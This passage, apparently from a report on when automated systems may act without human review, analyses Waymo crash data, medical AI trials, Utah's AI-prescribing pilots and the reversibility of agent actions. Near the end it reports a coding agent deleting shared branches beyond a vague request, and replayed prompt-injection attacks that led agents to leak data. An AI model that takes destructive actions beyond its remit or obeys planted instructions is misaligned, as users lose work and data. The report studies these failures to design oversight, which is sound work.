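Waymo excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car may have contributed, such as when a Waymo brakes oddly and two other drivers collide while avoiding it. Police data also omit vehicles that were not touched, so the comparison is consistent, but the exclusion could hide a kind of harm that automated cars cause more often than people do. Waymo also leaves out its parked cars and its freeway driving, which is still limited. None of the five areas gets much snow, and the human figures are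 not adjusted for time of day.

The data also omit every harm that doesn't involve a crash. If a robotaxi stops in a narrow street and holds up an ambulance for four minutes, the data don't include the delay unless there is also a crash. In 2021 and 2022, the California DMV received reports of driverless cars stopped in the road, although companies didn't have to report such events at the time. The DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) explains that remote staff could often get the car moving again, but sometimes the company had to retrieve it.

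California now requires companies to report each time a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and needs a person to drive or retrieve it. Waymo tests for the same problem, which it calls "impeded progress", but has not published its targets. The state's definition would not cover a delay that remote staff resolve after a few minutes, however badly timed it was. Neither the crash data nor these reports therefore fully measure how a robotaxi fleet affects a city's emergency services.

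The data are too limited to show much about deaths. At the national rate that RAND used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over 271.3 million miles. Waymo is now close to the 275 million miles needed to show that a car is no deadlier than the average driver, but that calculation assumes no deaths, and the national rate includes freeways and country roads. Waymo considers its mileage too low for a meaningful comparison and doesn't list fatal crashes separately.

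Waymo does have evidence from simulation. It reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Together with the fall in serious injuries, this makes a lower death rate likely. But human drivers had caused these crashes, so they don't include new mistakes a machine might make.

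The 271.3 million miles cover many versions of the software. Waymo pools them because splitting the data would leave too few crashes in each part to compare. The record therefore doesn't separately measure the safety of any one version, including the current one. It is better evidence about Waymo's process for developing and approving software, which has produced a series of releases that together have had few serious crashes.

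### Checks from outside the company

Waymo's staff helped write the studies behind this method, and the company publishes the results on its own website. The studies appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. Critics have still called for more independent evaluation (Quartz, 2026).

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, published such an evaluation in July 2026. It found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). The injury-crash figure is close to Waymo's own.

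The results for single cities were less consistent. Waymo had 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, where its own data show 90% fewer injury crashes. In Austin its crash rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers, though the sample was small. These figures include minor crashes, so they don't contradict Waymo's data, but they suggest the overall result is more reliable than any single city's.

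The IIHS study is an independent analysis, but it relies on mileage data from Waymo. Companies must report their crashes to NHTSA but not their mileage, and IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* notes that Waymo provides its driverless mileage voluntarily. Other companies don't, so outsiders can't tell how often their cars crash per mile. California's new rules require mileage data, which should allow at least some comparisons on the state's roads.

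Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) raises a different objection. It accepts the numbers but argues that being safer than human drivers, though better than nothing, is still an unacceptable standard. The average that Waymo beats includes people who are drunk, exhausted or reading their phones. Waymo replies that comparing its cars with this average shows what happens when they replace driving as it is now. The comparison is right for estimating how many injuries the cars prevent, but it doesn't determine how safe a company should have to make them.

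### The permission came before the record

Waymo drove these 271.3 million miles after it took the driver out, so they could not have informed that decision. The company published its safety framework in 2020, before it launched its fully driverless service in Phoenix, and based the decision to launch on tests, simulations and judgement. It describes the crash data as a check made after deployment and does not treat them as proof that a new release is safe enough.

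The record shows that Waymo's predictions were good enough in the places where it has operated. This makes its next prediction more believable, for instance about a city similar to Phoenix. It is much weaker support for the predictions of a company that has just finished its first 50,000 miles, since that company has different software and different people deciding when it is ready. Cruise also held California permits until the DMV suspended them in 2023. A regulator that grants permission based on a prediction therefore needs a way to find out quickly when the prediction was wrong.

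### The UN standard of a competent driver

In June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global regulation for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States supported the regulation, which was expected to enter into force about a month later.

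Like California, the UN forum wants a safety case from manufacturers, who must use simulation, track tests and trials on real roads to show that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The test environments, including simulators, must also meet credibility criteria. A simulator that makes pedestrians too predictable, for example, could make an unsafe car look safe.

Manufacturers also need a safety management system that covers the whole life of the product, from design to use on the road. California asks companies to describe such a system, while the UN regulation requires an audit of it. After approval, manufacturers must keep monitoring and reporting how their vehicles perform, and each vehicle must store safety-relevant data.

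The regulation requires a system to drive at least as well as a competent human driver. This can be a much stricter standard than matching the average driver. Suppose impaired drivers cover a tenth of all miles and crash ten times as often per mile as everyone else. If competent drivers have one crash per million miles, the average for all drivers is 1.9. A car with 1.5 crashes per million miles would crash 21% less often than average but 50% more often than a competent driver.

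Crash records can't easily show whether a car meets this standard. Waymo has looked into comparing its crash rate with that of unimpaired, attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state, so their crash rate can't be calculated. A manufacturer can instead test its system against a model of a competent driver in a range of situations, as Waymo does for collision avoidance. The result depends on which situations the testers choose and how quickly they assume a competent person would react.

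## Medicine: clinical trials and supervised starts

Medical regulators often ask for the main evidence before they approve a device, whereas Waymo removed its drivers on the basis of predictions and built up its crash record afterwards. The manufacturer tests the finished device in a clinical trial on a defined group of patients, and the device must meet targets set before anyone sees the results. Such trials are practical because many medical errors are far more common than fatal crashes. If a device misses one sick patient in eight, a trial with a few hundred patients is enough to detect the problem.

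### Diagnosing eye disease without a doctor

Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, is the main cause of blindness among working-age Americans. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as they should. IDx-DR is software that checks photographs of the retina taken in a primary care clinic, without a clinician having to look at them. Patients with more than mild disease get a referral to an eye specialist. In April 2018, IDx-DR became the first AI in any field of medicine that the FDA authorised to diagnose on its own.

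*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial that provided the evidence. Between January and July 2017, ten primary care clinics enrolled 900 adults who had diabetes but no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. This made the trial realistic, because similar staff would take the pictures when the software was later in use.

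To find out which patients had the disease, expert photographers then took a second set of images with better equipment, covering more than twice as much of the retina. Three experienced readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded these images by majority vote, without knowing the software's answer. IDx, the software's maker, paid for the trial. But an outside firm locked the software before the trial began and kept the results from IDx until the end, so the company couldn't adjust anything during the trial.

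The trial's two main measures were sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the software flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the software clears.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 85% | 82.5% |
| Rate that the statistical test had to rule out | 75% | 77.5% |
| Patients classified correctly | 173 of 198 | 556 of 621 |
| Reported result | 87.2% | 90.7% |
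| 95% confidence interval | 81.8% to 91.2% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The reported specificity is slightly higher than the rate calculated from the raw counts because the analysis corrects for the extra high-risk patients the trial recruited partway through.

Abràmoff and colleagues correctly report that the software's results exceeded both targets. But the confidence interval for sensitivity extends below the 85% target, so the trial ruled out a true rate of 75% but not 83%. Five more missed patients would have put sensitivity below the target. The specificity result is firmer because its whole interval is well above the target.

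The analysis also left out 73 patients. The reading centre had no complete grade for 40 of them. If the software had been wrong about all 40, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, still high enough to pass the statistical test. The software rejected the other 33 patients' photographs as too poor to judge, and ten of those patients had the disease. A clinic can handle such patients safely by sending them to a specialist.

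Among the 581 patients whom the software cleared, 25 had the disease, or about 4%. Among the 238 it flagged, 65 did not need a referral. A patient referred needlessly makes an extra visit to a specialist, while a missed case may go untreated until the next examination. Guidelines recommend that examination within a year, but many patients don't come back on time. Most of the missed cases were milder, and the software flagged all 16 patients with the most advanced form of retinopathy.

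In earlier studies that used the same grading standard, eye specialists who examined patients directly detected 33%, 34% and 73% of cases. The software looks good next to these figures, but the comparison is indirect because no specialists examined this trial's patients to provide a benchmark. The comparison also understates the benefit for patients who would otherwise have had no examination.

An almost identical version of the software had reached 97% sensitivity on laboratory images. The drop to 87% in real clinics had several likely causes, including less skilled photographers and a stricter reference standard. A regulator relying on the laboratory figure would have expected the software to miss about 6 of the 198 cases, but it missed 25.

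### An insulin pump tested without a control group

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin every day, and too much of it can leave them unconscious. The MiniMed 670G, which the FDA approved in September 2016 for people aged 14 and over, was the first commercial "hybrid closed-loop" pump. A sensor measures glucose under the skin, and the pump adjusts the background flow of insulin without anyone approving each change. The system is called a hybrid because the wearer still has to arrange the doses for meals.

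In the main trial, 94 adults and 30 adolescents used the system day and night for three months. *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes* gives their results before and during use. The last row shows HbA1c, a blood measure of average glucose over the previous months. Lower values are generally better.

| | Adults, before | Adults, with the system | Adolescents, before | Adolescents, with the system |
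|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time with glucose in the target range | 68.8% | 73.8% | 60.4% | 67.2% |
| Time with glucose too low | 6.4% | 3.4% | 4.3% | 2.8% |
| HbA1c | 7.3% | 6.8% | 7.7% | 7.1% |

All of these changes are in the right direction, but everybody in the trial used the new system. *Closed-loop for type 1 diabetes* points out that the lack of a control group limits conclusions about how well it works. People in a trial get extra training and attention, and they may manage their diabetes more carefully because researchers are watching. A control group with ordinary pumps would have had the same advantages, so the difference between the groups would have measured the effect of the automation.

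A later trial compared the 670G with its successor, the 780G. *New closed-loop insulin systems* reports that 780G users spent more time in the target glucose range and a similar amount of time below it. This helps in choosing between the two systems, but it still doesn't measure how much the 670G improved on an ordinary pump.

The safety result is also weak because it rests on only 31 years of pump use (124 people for three months each). Nobody in the main trial had severe low glucose or ketoacidosis, a dangerous condition caused by too little insulin. But by the zero-failure formula, the true rate of severe low-glucose episodes could still be as high as one per ten years of use, or 10,000 a year among 100,000 users. Ruling out a rate that high would take more patients or a longer trial, and a control group would not have helped.

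The pump also needs a person as its fallback. *Safety Evaluation of the MiniMed 670G System in Children*, a separate study of children aged 7 to 13, found that the system left automatic mode an average of 5.8 times a week per child, often after a long period of high glucose. A parent or child then had to manage the insulin. In this respect the pump resembles a level 3 car that prompts its driver to take over almost every day.

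### Defibrillators and the bystander's button

An automated external defibrillator (AED), found on the wall in many gyms and railway stations, can shock a heart out of certain dangerous rhythms, but it can't restart a heart that has no electrical activity. A bystander sticks two pads on the chest of a person who has collapsed, and the device analyses the heart's rhythm. If a shock could correct the rhythm, the device charges and prompts the bystander to press a button. The bystander can withhold the shock, but can't give one unless the device has detected such a rhythm. Fully automatic models have no shock button and deliver the shock after a warning.

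A defibrillator's shock button keeps the device at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer acts only if a person approves. Before pressing it, the bystander has to make sure that nobody is touching the patient, which the device can't detect. The bystander usually can't interpret a heart rhythm, so removing the button takes away this check but doesn't affect the diagnosis.

Manufacturers can test that diagnosis on recorded heart rhythms without risk to patients. In 1997 the American Heart Association recommended that the software detect more than 90% of cases of coarse ventricular fibrillation, the chaotic rhythm for which AEDs are mainly intended, and withhold the shock for more than 99% of normal rhythms. The standard for avoiding needless shocks is stricter because a shock can disturb a healthy heart. Untreated fibrillation kills within minutes, but a device that misses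 it will normally analyse the rhythm again a couple of minutes later.

The Public Access Defibrillation trial, published in 2004, tested whether bystanders would fetch the device and use it in time, which recorded rhythms can't show. It randomly assigned 993 community sites, such as shopping centres and apartment blocks, to have volunteers trained either in resuscitation alone or in resuscitation and the use of an AED. At the sites with AEDs, 30 people survived to leave hospital, compared with 15 at the others. This is stronger evidence for the step up than accuracy alone, because survival depends on the machine, the volunteers and the delay before treatment.

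### What trials miss

Trials are poor at finding rare harms. If one patient in 1,000 has a condition that makes a device dangerous, a trial with 900 patients has a 41% chance of including nobody with it. Even if one such patient takes part, the researchers may not recognise the pattern. Some faults also take years to develop. An AED may hang on a wall for most of a decade before anyone needs it, and testing its software doesn't test its battery. The FDA received about 72,000 reports of AED failures between 2005 and 2014, and in 2015 it moved the devices to its strictest approval route.

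Results may also not hold for new groups of patients. Only 7% of participants in the IDx-DR trial had type 1 diabetes, and fewer than 2% were Asian. Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant effect of race or ethnicity on accuracy, but the trial included too few Asian patients to detect one for that group. The manufacturer of the 670G tested it in younger children in a separate trial, which is the cautious way to extend a device's operating limits. That trial enrolled 105 children, and none had a severe episode of low glucose.

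A trial also can't prevent off-label use, which means using a device on patients or for purposes that the regulator hasn't approved. US doctors may generally do this if they think it is right for a patient. For example, the IDx-DR trial excluded people with persistent blurred vision, but a busy clinic might use the software on them anyway and wrongly reassure them.

A clear result from IDx-DR does not prove that a patient's eyes are healthy, because the system looks only for diabetic retinopathy. In the trial, it did not flag six patients with a possible sign of glaucoma, about two of whom probably had the disease, or 13 patients with signs that can indicate early macular degeneration. A specialist looking for retinopathy might have noticed either condition.

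Larger studies can fill some of these gaps after a device is on sale. EyeArt, a rival system, detected 95.7% of cases that needed referral across 30,405 consecutive screening episodes in England, according to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*. The same review notes that removing the clinician also removes a continual source of feedback. If no specialist reads the photographs, the clinic has no routine way to learn which ones the software misjudged.

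### Utah starts with real patients

In 2026 Utah tried a different approach with AI systems that prescribe medicines. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive state rules for a company. The company then uses its AI to treat real patients. At first, doctors check every decision the AI makes before it takes effect, and eventually they check only a sample.

Nolla Health's pilot lets adults get new prescriptions for acne creams and gels without seeing a doctor. It does not cover severe acne or medicines taken by mouth. The AI uses photographs of the face and answers to set questions, and it can choose only from pre-approved treatments, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) reports that the service starts at $4.99 a month.

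The other company, Doctronic, has been renewing prescriptions since January 2026. Its list of about 190 drugs covers chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle, and the system checks a national database for a more recent prescription. The AI then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in health. It can renew a prescription for up to 90 days but can't change the dose or supply controlled drugs. Cases that seem complicated go to a doctor.

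The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the stages for Doctronic. The last two rows of the table apply the zero-failure formula, at 95% confidence, to a run with no failures.

| | Nolla Health | Doctronic |
|---|---|---|
| Task | New prescriptions for acne | Renewals of about 190 drugs |
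| A doctor approves every prescription in advance | First 100 patients | First 250 patients |
| A doctor reviews every decision afterwards | Up to the 500th patient | Next 1,000 patients |
| After that | A weekly sample | 5–10% of renewals each month |
| Highest error rate still plausible after a perfect first stage | 3% | 1.2% |
| Highest error rate still plausible after two perfect stages | 0.6% | 0.24% |

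ASCO AI in Oncology describes Nolla's second stage as covering 500 patients on its own. If so, two perfect stages would cover 600 patients and lower the limit to 0.5%.

An error rate of 3% might be tolerable for acne creams, since most mistakes would mean an irritated face or a few wasted weeks. It would be alarming for some of the drugs on Doctronic's list, which includes flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythms, and the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. If each patient renews one prescription, Doctronic's first stage averages little more than one patient per drug. Common drugs will account for most of the renewals, so doctors may see no cases for some of the others. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a much better test, in which doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, but the agreement refers only to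 the first 250 patients.

Nolla's AI is unlikely to get 100 agreements in a row. The company reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in earlier cases. At exactly 96%, the chance of 100 straight agreements is under 2%, and the company should expect about four disagreements. After four in 100, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 9%. Some disagreements would be matters of taste, such as which of two similar creams to try first, so someone has to decide in advance which ones count as errors and how many errors are too many.

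The Doctronic agreement lists "benchmarks" for each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the AI and how often pharmacists ask for a doctor's review, but it sets no minimum scores. The state has said that the system must demonstrate "consistent safety" before it moves to the next phase, and the state can end the agreement at any time for any reason. This gives officials a lot of flexibility, but it makes it hard for anyone else to tell whether a system has passed, whereas a failure in the IDx-DR trial would have been obvious to everyone.

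The later samples can reveal common problems but are unlikely to include rare ones. Suppose Doctronic renews 2,000 prescriptions a month and makes a dangerous mistake in one in every 1,000. A random 5% sample would have about a 10% chance of including at least one of that month's two mistakes.

### Doctronic's first results

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate 97% of the time.

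The 97% agreement rate is biased upward because the second doctor saw only cases in which the first had disagreed with the AI. A second opinion could therefore raise the rate but never lower it. A fairer method would also have sent the second doctor some of the cases in which the first had agreed.

The doctors worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI didn't ask about a new symptom, the doctor might have had no way of knowing about it. In the IDx-DR trial, by contrast, the experts worked from a separate and better set of images. Utah has started an independent review of Doctronic's data, which should help reduce the reliance on the company's own doctors. Only a separate interview or the patient's medical records would help catch information the AI missed.

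The AI didn't recommend renewal in 28% of cases, and doctors thought it was too cautious in about 31% of those. Such mistakes are fairly safe while a doctor is available to take over. Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company can now tune the system to approve more renewals. Doing so may well help patients, but the 91% figure would then apply to an older version of the system.

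Doctronic had applied to the programme with a study of 500 urgent-care visits, in which its AI's treatment plans matched those of doctors 99.2% of the time. Agreement on renewals has been clearly lower. The tasks and the measures of agreement differ, so the AI may not have got worse, but the earlier figure was a poor predictor of agreement on renewals.

About three months into the pilot, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors as posing between no risk and minor-to-moderate risk. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, most of which it planned to measure in later phases. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, adds that doctors agreed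 with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, and that one drug had been removed from the list.

The lack of incidents is reassuring, but it is weak evidence of what the AI would do alone, because a doctor still had to approve every renewal. Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in this first phase. Fierce Healthcare says doctors will check 10% of cases in the next phase, but the agreement requires them to review every decision for the next 1,000 patients. With a 10% check, doctors would review the cases of about 100 of those patients, and finding no errors would only rule out error rates above 3%.

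### The doctors' objections

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. They had learned of the pilot only after it started. They also said that renewing a prescription is not routine, because the doctor is supposed to reassess the patient, adjust the dose if necessary, and check for side effects and drug interactions. Without these checks, they warned, patients could stay on outdated or unsuitable treatment for months or years.

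The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce replied that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before the launch, that the AI asks the questions a doctor would ask, and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. The doctor's approval is a good reason not to stop the first phase, but it doesn't address the board's concern about the later phases, in which a patient could receive the drug before any doctor had seen the case.

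Months before the board's letter, Doctronic had argued in its proposal to the state that doctors often renew prescriptions without any clinical contact with the patient. If so, an AI that asks eight sets of questions might be more careful than current practice. It might also help patients who would otherwise stop taking their medicine because they can't get an appointment. The board and Doctronic could each be right about different doctors. To find out, a trial would have to randomly assign patients to the AI or to their usual route and compare missed doses, side effects and hospital visits. Utah's pilot has no such control group, so, like the 670G trial, it can't show how much of any result is due to the machine.

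One practical compromise would be to give the AI access to each patient's existing health record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examines this idea, and the state's slides for the board list improved health-record requirements among the changes to the pilot. The state has also set up a joint working group with the board. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to push for strong safeguards and preserve physician oversight.

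Other doctors accept AI prescribing in principle but want stricter requirements. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania, who thinks Utah has in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human. He and other experts argue that AI systems that prescribe should meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors, who train and take examinations for years. The comparison is imperfect because examiners can assume that a person who passes has ordinary common sense, but can't safely assume the same of software.

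The companies carry some of the risk. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm caused by its AI's output. Doctronic has malpractice insurance. The manufacturer of IDx-DR accepts contractual liability in place of the clinician, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional. Liability gives a company a reason to be careful, but it helps an injured patient only if someone can trace the injury to the prescription.

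It is also unclear whether Utah's permission is enough. A state can waive its own laws but not federal ones, and the FDA regulates medical devices. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's pilot raises the questions of whether the system is a device and whether it needed FDA review before launch. Doctronic considers its AI part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Its executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

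Utah has approved two more pilots, one for routine prescription renewals and one for pelvic floor therapy. Neither had begun by early October. In its slides, the state asks the licensing board to help evaluate about 40 more proposals. Reviewing that many would be easier if each company had to state its pass marks in advance, as IDx did.

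## Undoing errors and stopping safely

A few hundred checked prescriptions might be enough evidence to let an AI prescribe acne creams but far too few for heart drugs, even if it makes mistakes equally often with both. The more harm an error does, the rarer errors must be before it makes sense to remove the person, and the longer it takes to show that they are that rare.

### When acting alone pays

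Removing a reviewer saves the cost of their time but lets through errors they would have caught. Letting the system act alone pays when

saving per action > added error rate × loss per uncorrected error

The added error rate is how much more often things go wrong without the reviewer. In the hospital example, removing a radiologist who caught half of the software's errors added 51 mistakes per 10,000 scans, or about 0.5%.

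Suppose an office agent has that same added error rate in two jobs, and each human approval costs 50 cents. In one job, it updates customers' addresses in a database that keeps the old versions, so fixing a mistake costs $10 in staff time. In the other, it emails contracts to customers, and sending one to the wrong customer reveals confidential terms, which costs $2,000 on average.

| | Updating an address | Emailing a contract |
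|---|---|---|
| Saving per action | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Added error rate | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Loss per uncorrected error | $10 | $2,000 |
| Added loss per action | $0.05 | $10 |
| Result of acting alone | Gains $0.45 per action | Loses $9.50 per action |
| Highest added error rate at which acting alone pays | 5% | 0.025% |
| Clean actions needed to show this at 95% confidence | 60 | 12,000 |

The last row uses the zero-failure formula, with the cautious assumption that the reviewer would have caught every error. An error that does 200 times as much damage requires 200 times as much evidence.

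Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives the same rule from the reviewer's side, allowing for errors that remain after review. If checking an item costs more than the errors it would remove would cost, review isn't worthwhile, however unreliable the software is. *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) reaches an equivalent condition for choosing between an agent and a chat assistant. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, had already proposed choosing between a person and a machine by comparing the expected cost of each one's misses and false alarms.

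A system can also apply the rule case by case. LookOut, an experimental Microsoft calendar assistant from the late 1990s, read a user's email and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. As Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, explains, it then did nothing, asked, or went ahead. If we leave out the option of asking, it should act when the probability exceeds

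cost of an unwanted action / (cost of an unwanted action + benefit of a wanted one)

If an unwanted action does as much harm as a wanted one does good, the system should act only when the probability that the user wants the action is above 50%. If the harm is 99 times as large as the good, the threshold rises to 99%. Reducing the harm from mistakes therefore lets a system act on weaker evidence about what the user wants, provided its probabilities are roughly right.

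The rule has two serious gaps. First, a company may collect the savings while its customers bear the losses, so the calculation has to include other people's losses. Second, an average can hide a single error large enough to bankrupt the company. Lonkar's framework addresses the second gap by setting a maximum rate for each critical kind of error, regardless of savings elsewhere.

### Undoing, stopping and compensating

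People use "reversible" for three different abilities. Undoing restores the earlier state. Stopping prevents further harm but leaves the existing harm in place. Compensating adds something new, such as a refund, to make up for the harm.

An insulin pump can stop dosing when glucose is falling, but it can't remove the insulin it has already given, which keeps working for hours. If the pump has given far too much, the wearer can still be in danger after it stops correctly. The wearer compensates for the excess insulin by eating sugar.

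| Machine | How it stops | How long stopping stays safe | What stopping can't undo | Possible compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | Pulls over and parks | Hours in a parking space, much less on a motorway shoulder | Injuries from a crash | Medical care and damages |
| Drone | Returns or lands | As long as needed on empty ground; a drone still flying home has only its battery | Damage below, or a parcel dropped in the wrong garden | Repairs, or a second delivery |
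| Insulin pump | Suspends dosing | A few hours, until the lack of insulin becomes dangerous | Insulin already in the body | Sugar |
| AI agent | Pauses or ends its run | Depends on the unfinished task | Messages and payments already sent | Corrections and refunds |

Whether each safe state in the table is actually safe depends on the surroundings. A drone that lands where it is will be harmless in a field but dangerous on a motorway. Whoever approves a system has to check that help will arrive before the safe state becomes dangerous.

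Software is usually easy to stop, but undoing what it has done is harder than people may expect. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context, which a user can always roll back, from its effects on the outside world, which a user can roll back only partly. For example, rewinding a conversation with an agent doesn't unsend an email it has already sent.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for a true undo: someone has a full record of the earlier state, the agent or whoever it works for already has the authority to restore it, and nobody outside has seen the changed state or acted on it. A log of every change might meet only the first condition.

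### How many agent actions are irreversible

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, the individual actions that agents took through the company's public interface for developers. It estimated that 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

That is about 8,000 actions in the sample. If they were spread evenly, an agent that takes 100 actions to finish a task would have a 55% chance of taking at least one irreversible action. Irreversible actions probably cluster in certain jobs, so many tasks will have none and some will have several.

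The estimate has several limits. Claude, Anthropic's own model, classified the calls, and privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand. Claude classified each call separately, so the figure could miss a series of harmless-looking steps that together have a permanent effect. Some calls came from tests with nothing real at stake. The sample covers one provider over a few months, and nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where actions are unusually easy to undo. The share of irreversible calls could be much higher among agents that handle payments or correspondence.

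Counting the available tools gives a very different result. Waghmare and Sufi's draft register of 536 tools that agents can use classifies 62% as having no effect on the outside world and 21% as irreversible. Agents mostly read and edit, so they can have many dangerous tools that they seldom use. Classifying tools is also difficult. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them, with suggestions from an AI, he agreed with the draft on only 75 and rated 67 as harder to undo than the draft did. If people who wrote the definitions disagree this often, a model's estimate of 0.8% can't be very precise.

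### Sorting agent actions by consequence

Coding agents take thousands of small actions, so asking about each one is impractical. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers:

- **Reading.** The agent can search and read files freely, because this changes nothing.
- **Edits inside the project.** The agent can also change these files without a check, because version control, which stores earlier versions, lets the user review the changes.
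- **Everything else.** An automated reviewer checks shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project before they run.

The safety of the second tier depends on which versions the user has saved. Version control can't restore a paragraph that they typed ten minutes ago and never saved to it.

A case from Anthropic's internal incident log shows why the third tier exists. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". In version control, a branch is a separate line of work that may be stored on the user's computer, on a server shared with colleagues, or both. The agent listed the branches on the server and deleted those that matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

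Deleting a local copy of a branch does almost no harm if the branch is still on the server, but deleting the shared branch can destroy a colleague's work unless somebody has a recent copy. The two commands look similar, so commands have to be sorted by what they affect, not by whether they contain the word "delete". Anthropic says auto mode would now block this deletion because the request was vague and the action destructive.

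In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) proposes a similar rule for security software. He considers reversibility the most important of five criteria because it "converts an error into a cost". Under his rule, software may disconnect a company's live server from the network by itself if someone has tested an automatic way to restore it. Otherwise, a person has to approve the disconnection.

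Designers can sometimes make an action reversible instead of asking a person to approve it. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, call this write staging. The agent prepares a draft or a pending record, and the official record changes only when someone commits the draft. A person can discard a wrong draft with one click. Staging offers no protection if the agent can commit its own drafts and does so immediately.

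### Information that has got out

Nobody can undo a disclosure. Deleting a public message stops new readers from seeing it, but people who have already read it still know what it said. How much a later action can limit the harm depends on what leaked. A company can replace a leaked password, which works well if it does so before anyone uses the old one, but it can't replace a patient's medical history.

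Whether an email counts as reversible also depends on who receives it. Anthropic gives an email to a customer as its example of an irreversible action. Safin and Balta describe a public office where an agent forwards incoming documents by email to the responsible department. They class these emails as reversible because the staff who receive them can correct a wrong delivery. That classification is reasonable for an ordinary form, but less so for a disciplinary complaint sent to the person it is about.

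Reading can also cause harm. An agent that has read a confidential file can leak it by requesting a web address that contains the data. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded tests in which attackers had planted instructions for agents, and identified the harmful action in 29 successful attacks. A rule that required approval for writing but not for reading would have paused 18 of them. A stricter rule, which also treated web requests as possible leaks once the agent had read data, would have paused all 29 and added only nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs. The replay can't show whether users would have refused the harmful actions.

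### Small changes that add up

Each address in the earlier example is easy to correct. But if a faulty update makes the agent get 10,000 of them wrong, one person spending ten minutes on each would need about 42 working weeks to fix them all, and letters would go to the wrong houses in the meantime. Limiting how many changes an agent can make before somebody checks a sample keeps the number of errors to fix manageable.

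Errors also spread when later actions build on earlier ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds this effect to the break-even calculation. Under the simple rule, an agent whose expected harm per action is a third of the cost of review should always act alone, but in the worked example with spreading errors, the best share of unreviewed actions falls to 78%.

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested whether damage accumulates over many small edits. They gave 19 models pairs of instructions, the second reversing the first, such as splitting an accounting ledger into separate files by category and then merging them back in date order. A perfect editor would end up with the original document. After 20 edits, three of the best models available in April 2026 had corrupted 25% of the content on average, or about 1.4%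 per edit.

Those models are now old, and newer ones may do better. Results also varied by document type, and most of the models handled Python code almost perfectly. But the experiment shows that an agent can make new errors when asked to reverse its own edit, because the reversal is another edit. People often overlook this risk, which restoring a saved copy avoids.

### Errors found too late

Suppose staff notice 95% of the wrong addresses quickly, at a cost of $10 each, but discover the other 5% only after a stranger has received a customer's new bank card, at a cost of $2,000 each. The average loss per error rises from $10 to $109.50. This exceeds the break-even loss of $100 at an added error rate of 0.5%, so the agent should no longer update addresses alone.

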